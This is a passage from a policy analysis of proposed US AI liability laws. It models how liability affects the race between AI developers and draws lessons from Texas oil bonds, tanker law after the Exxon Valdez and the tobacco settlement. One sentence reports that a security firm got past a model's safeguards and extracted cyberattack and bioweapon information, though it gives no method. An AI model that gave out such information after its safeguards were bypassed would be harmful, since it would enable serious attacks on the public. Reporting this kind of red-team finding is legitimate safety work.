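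The draft would replace the laws it blocks with its own requirements. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that large frontier developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. The Secretary of Commerce could also set minimum quality standards. These requirements resemble the common minimum in the argument about races more closely than most liability rules do, though they would cover only the largest developers.

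The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and it would let states protect victims more strongly. Every developer would then face at least the federal rule, but liability beyond it could vary by state.

### Foreign developers

A law for domestic developers can also cover foreign ones that sell in the country. The AI LEAD Act would require a foreign developer to appoint a permanent US resident to receive legal papers before it offered a product to Americans. An injured customer could then start a lawsuit without having to serve the company abroad. The Act would bar a developer that refused to appoint anyone from deploying its products in the United States, and the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the ban.

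Liability should work fairly well against a foreign company that sells subscriptions to Americans, because it has income to lose. It works less well if the company keeps no money in the United States, because a victim who wins in an American court may then have to ask a court in the developer's home country to enforce the judgment.

The developer of a free model might have no American office, customers or income. A court could order it to withdraw the model, but Americans who had already downloaded copies could keep using them and share them. The ARCH Act applies to any model that someone accesses from the state, but victims would have to prove that the developer had crossed the computing threshold, and the records might be in another country. The Act also exempts businesses that host or use the model, so victims might have nobody they could realistically sue under it.

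The ARCH Act could even make American developers pay for harm caused by their foreign rivals' models. It covers everyone in a model's "chain of development", including the developer of any model whose outputs were used to train it, a practice called distillation. If a foreign company distilled an American model and released a dangerous copy, victims would have good reason to sue the American company, because they could collect full damages from any developer in the chain. The American company could argue that its contribution was too remote to make it liable. The risk of such lawsuits would at least give American developers another reason to prevent copying.

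Under the AI LEAD Act, a business that used or operated a model can be liable in place of its developer if the developer is outside the court's jurisdiction or can't pay. Suppose a hospital can pay an American developer $200,000 a year for a model, or download a foreign one and run it for $140,000 a year. Each model is expected to cause $100,000 of harm a year for which its developer would be liable. If the American developer can pay, the court will dismiss the claim against the hospital. But if the foreign developer is outside the court's jurisdiction, the hospital would have to pay for the harm its model caused. The foreign model's expected cost to the hospital would then be $240,000 a year, $40,000 more than the American model's.

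The same rule would apply if an American start-up couldn't pay for the harm it caused. Its customers would bear the risk and should demand a lower price, so having few assets would be less of an advantage. Rich developers would gain a selling point, as critics who think equal rules favour established companies might expect.

The rule wouldn't deter a criminal who runs a downloaded model at home. According to 葉, the British security company Mindgard got around the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and obtained dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Policymakers could ban open-weight models, but more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged them not to.

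### Losing ground abroad

Liability at home could leave the ranking among American developers unchanged while all of them lost ground to foreign rivals. At the Senate hearing in September 2026 where Hawley argued for liability, most of his fellow Republicans stressed competition with China instead. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes Joni Ernst warning that the country must not "fall behind China".

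The contest model can include a foreign firm. Suppose two American firms have abilities of 3 and 2.5, a foreign firm has an ability of 2, and the prize is still 100. Each unit of skipped safety work costs a firm 1 without liability and 1.5 with it. A firm's chance of winning is

1 − 2*c*/*C*,

where *c* is its cost per unit divided by its ability, and *C* is the sum of *c* for all three firms.

| Who is liable | First American firm's chance | Second American firm's chance | Foreign firm's chance | First American firm skips | Second American firm skips | Foreign firm skips |
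|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 46% | 35% | 19% | 24.8 | 22.8 | 15.3 |
| The American firms | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 15.6 | 12.5 | 23.4 |
| All three | 46% | 35% | 19% | 16.6 | 15.2 | 10.2 |

When only the American firms are liable, the first stays ahead of the second, but the foreign firm draws level with it. The foreign firm also skips about 50% more safety work than it did before. Even so, the winner skips about 18 units of safety work on average, compared with 22 if no firm were liable. The rule therefore still makes the race safer, but it puts the American firms at a disadvantage they wouldn't face if it covered all three firms.

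How serious this is depends partly on the size of the American lead. Comparing released models on tests gives only a rough idea of that lead, because test scores may not show how far apart the developers are in the race to build much stronger systems.

In Gan's formula, a three-month lead gives a developer a 56% chance of beating a single rival. If liability delayed the leader by six weeks, its chance would fall to 53%. If liability delayed it by six months, it would be three months behind, with a 44% chance. A six-month lead would give a 61% chance, which would fall to 59% after a six-week delay. The objection is therefore much stronger against a rule that delays American developers by months than against one that delays them by a few weeks. Nobody has measured how much delay liability would cause, though Weil expects it to slow development little when a model's benefits clearly exceed its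 risks.

A delay might also slow foreign developers. If they catch up partly by distilling American models, they will wait longer for the next one to copy. This would protect some of the American lead, but not against a foreign company that makes its own discoveries.

Supporters of liability can add that careless developers may lose their lead through theft. Suppose that stealing an American model would let a foreign rival catch up completely, and that six weeks of security work would make theft impossible. With a three-month lead, the work would save at least as much lead time as it used, on average, only if the chance of theft was at least 50%. With a six-month lead, a 25% chance would be enough. Security alone is therefore unlikely to justify a long delay to someone who cares only about staying ahead of China, unless theft is very likely.

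## What liability did to market positions in other industries

Nobody has measured how liability affects a race between AI developers, but economists have studied other industries in which rich and poor companies faced the same rule. Small firms' market position weakened in Texas oil production once they had to insure themselves, but it seems to have improved in hazardous work where insurance wasn't required. In oil shipping, the largest companies took over more of the dangerous work. In tobacco, companies outside a national settlement took sales from those that paid for it.

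### A bond for every oil producer in Texas

Oil and gas producers in Texas are supposed to plug wells they no longer use, because old wells can leak methane and pollute groundwater. A small producer could escape much of this cost by going bankrupt and leaving its "orphan wells" to the state. To make this harder, the legislature passed a law in June 2001 that required every producer to obtain a bond. A bond works much like insurance, because the company that issues it pays some of the clean-up costs if the producer doesn't. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that premiums depended on a producer's ability to cover environmental costs and its safety record. Premiums therefore reflected risk, unlike the equal contributions that nuclear operators owe after an accident.

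Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the law's effects using its gradual phase-in. Texas producers renew their operating licences once a year, in a month that the state regulator assigns. From March 2002 a producer needed a bond to renew, so the requirement reached different firms in different months until February 2003. In September 2002, for example, a firm with an April renewal already had its bond, while one with a January renewal could operate without one for four more months. Both faced the same oil prices, and neither had chosen its month. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* finds no evidence that the groups differed in size before the law, so the bond probably caused any gap that opened between them during the phase-in.

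The table shows what share of firms left the industry each year. Years run from March to February, so the requirement took effect during 2002.

| Size of firm | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
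| All firms | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

More than a quarter of the smallest producers, those with revenue below about $27,000 a year, left within a year, while the largest left at about the usual rate. The exit rate in Texas rose by 7.5 percentage points compared with neighbouring Louisiana, where the Texas law didn't apply, so a wider slump in the oil industry doesn't explain the jump. Fewer firms of every size left in 2003 than in 2001, so the bond may have sped up the exit of some that would soon have closed anyway.

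Many of the smaller firms that stayed produced less. Output at the smallest 80% fell by about 5% when the requirement began to apply to them, whereas renewing a licence in other years had no measurable effect. The smallest 60% also transferred 15.6% of their leases (sites where they had the right to produce) to unrelated operators in the first year, compared with 9.0% in the surrounding years. For their best leases, the share rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. Most of the production that small firms gave up moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The rest had come from expensive sites that may have cost society more than they were worth.

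Boomhower's model explains why good sites changed hands. Larger firms invest more and get more oil out of a good site, but small firms can outbid them for some of these sites because bankruptcy lets them ignore part of the damage they might do. The bond took away much of that advantage. Critics who worry about developers with little to lose would predict this result from a risk-based premium. Those who worry about small firms can cite the same figures, since the number of producers fell and the larger ones gained. The issuer's own costs can also make a bond more expensive than the risk justifies, so some of the firms that left may have been safe.

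The bond was unlikely to change which firm led the industry. Based on the size limits in Boomhower's appendix, the smallest 80% of firms together produced at most about 96 million barrels of oil equivalent a year, while the largest single producer averaged 87 million. If all the smaller firms cut their output by 5%, they gave up less than 5 million barrels a year in total. The gap between large and small producers widened, but no small producer had been close to first place.

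### Safety after the bond

After the requirement, smaller producers that left the industry abandoned about three wells for every 100 leases they had operated, down from about nine. Across the state, the number of newly orphaned wells fell from about 16 a month to about 3.

Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a third per lease among the smaller firms and hardly changed among the largest. The improvement came partly from firms taking more care and partly from the worst offenders leaving. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% after allowing for what happened in Louisiana. About half of the blowout records don't clearly identify the company, so Boomhower couldn't show which firms had improved.

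The bonds seem to have done this while covering only part of the harm. Boomhower roughly estimates that an orphan well causes about $120,000 of damage, mostly through the risk to groundwater. Plugging one costs the state about $14,000, and the bonds often didn't cover even that. According to *A Cleaner Path for Oil in Texas* (2020), a report by the advocacy group Environment Texas, bond money from bankrupt companies paid for less than 16% of what the state spent on plugging wells in the 2015 fiscal year. A modest bond can still change behaviour, because a producer that can't get one can't renew its licence. Trout hopes the insurer of the leading AI developers would have a similar power to refuse cover.

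Even with the law, Texas had thousands of unused wells in 2025, when the governor had another bill to sign that would put more of the responsibility on oil companies (Texas Public Radio, 2025). Producers can also pass on their obligations by transferring their wells. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman) finds that low-revenue American wells are especially likely to go to low-revenue firms. These wells keep producing about as much as similar ones, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. An AI developer might likewise sell an old model to a company that couldn't pay for the harm the model caused.

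Texas oil production resembles AI development in one important way, since firms with very unequal assets faced the same rule and some could do more damage than they could pay for. But Texas had more than 8,000 producers, far more than there are frontier AI developers. Insurers could also judge the familiar risks of oil production from each firm's record, while the risks of frontier AI are much harder to judge. And a developer that spends an extra month on safety might lose first place, whereas a driller would sell its oil a month later at roughly the same price. The study is therefore good evidence that making firms with few assets insure themselves can improve safety, but weak evidence about how liability affects the ranking of close rivals.

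### Small firms in hazardous work

Liability without compulsory insurance may have had the opposite effect on small firms. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied industries in which workers could develop a disease long after exposure to a hazard. A company that expects such claims has years to prepare. It can close a dangerous part of its operations and buy the same product or service from a small supplier. By the time the workers fall ill, the supplier may have no money or no longer exist.

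Ringleb and Wiggins studied how often small firms entered different American industries between 1967 and 1980, when liability to workers grew sharply. They measured danger by how often workers came into contact with known or suspected carcinogens. They found that small firms entered the more dangerous industries at a higher rate, and concluded that attempts to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by roughly 20%.

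van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, give another possible reason for the same result. Small firms that can't pay full damages have lower costs, so they can charge less and win customers even if no large company ever hands over its dangerous work. They regard this as an addition to the original explanation, partly because a later study of the same data found more direct signs that companies in dangerous industries were doing less of their own production.

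The two explanations have different consequences for the ranking. If a large company outsources the dangerous step, it transfers the risk but keeps its customers and its place. If small firms undercut it, it loses sales and perhaps its place. The number of new firms can't show which happened, because a thousand small suppliers might depend on a few large customers that are as dominant as ever. It also can't show whether workers became safer.

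van 't Veld and colleagues also work out when liability would favour large firms instead. One sufficient condition is that a firm twice the size has no more accidents in total, as long as it spends the same amount on safety per unit of output. The larger firm can then spread the cost of each accident over twice as many sales. Theft of an AI model might meet this condition, but bad advice from a chatbot probably wouldn't, because it grows with the number of users. Liability for theft could therefore help a large developer against a small one, while liability for bad advice helped the small one if it couldn't pay its damages.

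Harm from hazardous work appears after a long delay, so it is a poor guide to an AI accident that causes all its damage in a week. It is more useful for understanding the temptation to move risk elsewhere. For example, a leading developer could pay a small company to run its most dangerous tests, which would preserve the leader's position without making the country safer.

### Oil tankers after the Exxon Valdez

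Many people expected oil companies to respond this way after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 raised the federal limits on liability (the lowest rose from $250,000 to $10 million) and expressly let states impose more liability. In *Liability and Organizational Choice*, Brooks (2002) counts 20 coastal states that set no limit. Tanker owners warned that large, responsible companies would withdraw and leave the trade to companies with a single ship and few other assets.

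Brooks found the reverse in shipments of crude oil between American ports. The table gives the share of these shipments that the major oil companies carried, their share of the American tanker fleet, and the amount of oil that tankers and barges spilled.

| Year | Crude shipped (million tons) | Majors' share of shipments | Majors' share of the fleet | Oil spilled (million gallons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
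| 1989 | 182 | 29% | 31% | 12.0 |
| 1990 | 176 | 62% | 30% | 6.0 |
| 1991 | 171 | 64% | 31% | 0.3 |
| 1993 | 148 | 67% | 34% | 0.8 |
| 1996 | 128 | 67% | 42% | 1.4 |

British law didn't change much in these years, and the majors' shipments between British ports rose by only 12% from 1989 to 1990 before falling back. In the United States, the amount they moved by tanker more than doubled.

That is fast for an Act passed during 1990, especially since the majors' share of the fleet barely moved for another two years. The shipment figures are based on who operated the ships and the fleet figures on who owned them, so the majors may have begun operating ships they didn't own.

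The majors had good reason to keep the work. If an oil company hires a carrier that can't pay for a spill, a court may make the oil company pay the rest, and the public may blame it either way. In Brooks's example, a spill costs 1,000 and the carrier owns only 500. Hiring the carrier is cheaper for the oil company as long as its chance of having to pay the remaining damages is below 70%. If a spill costs 2,000, that threshold falls to 57%. Heavier liability can therefore lead a rich company to do dangerous work itself, because hiring a careless contractor becomes too expensive. Wood later found support for this in *An Investigation of Liability and the Oil Tanker Market*. Tankers belonging to the major oil companies were more likely than others to call at ports where the oil's owner could be liable as well as the ship's.

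Some companies tried to limit what they could lose. Exxon moved its shipping into a subsidiary with a different name, though it denied doing so to avoid liability. Brooks counts subsidiaries as part of the majors, so the shipments in the table don't show how much of the parent companies' money was at risk. van 't Veld and colleagues report that companies with a single ship owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Most of that rise may have come before the Act, but it suggests that larger shipments by the majors could coexist with more single-ship companies.

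Spills fell from an average of 3.8 million gallons a year from 1980 to 1988, before the Exxon Valdez, to 0.8 million from 1991 to 1996. Domestic shipments of crude also declined, but by much less. The Act also required new safety features, including double hulls by 2010, and oil companies carried out stricter inspections of the ships they hired. It is unclear from these figures how much of the drop was due to liability and how much to these other measures.

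Of these industries, oil shipping most resembles frontier AI because it has a few rich companies, many poorer ones, and accidents that are rare but enormous. Small firms may have gained in hazardous work but not in Texas or at sea, possibly because of who else was responsible for what they couldn't pay. In Texas the issuer of the bond was responsible for some of it, and at sea the oil company might have been, but in hazardous work often nobody was. Under the AI LEAD Act, a business that used a poorly funded developer's model could be in the oil company's position.

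The comparison with oil tankers fails because oil companies weren't in a race like the one between AI developers. Tankers were a mature technology, and an oil company didn't take the lead in its industry by delivering crude a few weeks before a rival. Brooks shows who carried the oil but not whether Exxon's or Chevron's rank in the industry changed, so we can't tell from the tanker case whether the leading AI developers would keep their order.

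### Cigarette makers outside the settlement

In November 1998 the four largest American cigarette makers settled with 46 states, which had accused them of fraud that raised public health care costs. They and the companies that joined later agreed to yearly payments totalling $206 billion. Each company's payment depends on its current share of the national market. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus Brief in Fifth Circuit Tobacco Master Settlement Case* puts the added cost at about 35 cents a pack. Companies that didn't join owed nothing under the settlement and could sell more cheaply.

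The states had a financial reason to close this gap. Under the settlement, they receive less if outsiders take enough of the market from the companies that joined. Troutman Sanders' *MSA Arbitration Heats Up Over Escrow Refunds* explains that the cut applies only if an economic consultant finds that the settlement contributed significantly to the loss. A state can avoid the cut by passing and enforcing a law that removes the outsiders' cost advantage. Under the version in an Alaska Legislature bill file, a manufacturer must either join the settlement or put a fixed amount per unit sold into escrow, in case the state later wins a judgment against it. The escrow requirement is similar to a minimum asset requirement that grows with sales.

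Early versions had a loophole. Maryland's law let an outsider reclaim any deposit above the amount that Maryland would have received if the company had joined. Suppose a state was entitled to 2% of the national payments, and an outsider sold all its cigarettes there. If the outsider had joined, the state would have received only 2% of its payments, so the outsider could reclaim about 98% of its deposit. A company that sold in only a few states could therefore keep most of its advantage.

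Before the settlement, the four original companies sold nearly all American cigarettes. *Tobacco Product Manufacturers Market Share and Potential NPM Adj Amounts* (2022), from the National Association of Attorneys General, shows their share falling from 84.8% to 79.2% over the eleven most recent years it covers. The share of companies that joined the settlement later rose from 9.3% to 11.0%, and that of companies outside it rose from 5.9% to 9.9%. The original companies were still far ahead as a group, but companies outside the settlement kept gaining share long after states had passed laws to make them pay.

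It is unclear how much of this the settlement caused. In *Small tobacco companies cry foul*, a letter defending the small companies, Rowland blames the larger companies' falling sales on the decline in smoking, state taxes and their failure to compete on price. Abrams also blames higher state taxes for an earlier shift to cheaper brands in *Big Tobacco's Market Share Stabilizes*, a bond dealer's commentary. A tax applies to every company, but it can make smokers look for a cheaper pack.

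The settlement is poor evidence about safety. A company's payment depends on how much it sells, not on how dangerous its cigarettes are, so making them less harmful wouldn't lower its bill. The harm is also common and well known, unlike a rare AI catastrophe. But the charge fell on a few dominant companies while others escaped it, as could happen under an AI liability law that has a computing threshold or can't reach foreign developers. The original cigarette makers could lose sales for years and remain far ahead, whereas an AI developer with a three-month lead has much less room to lose ground to a rival that doesn't pay. A state could ask that rival to put money into escrow for each sale, but this would achieve nothing if the rival gave its model away.
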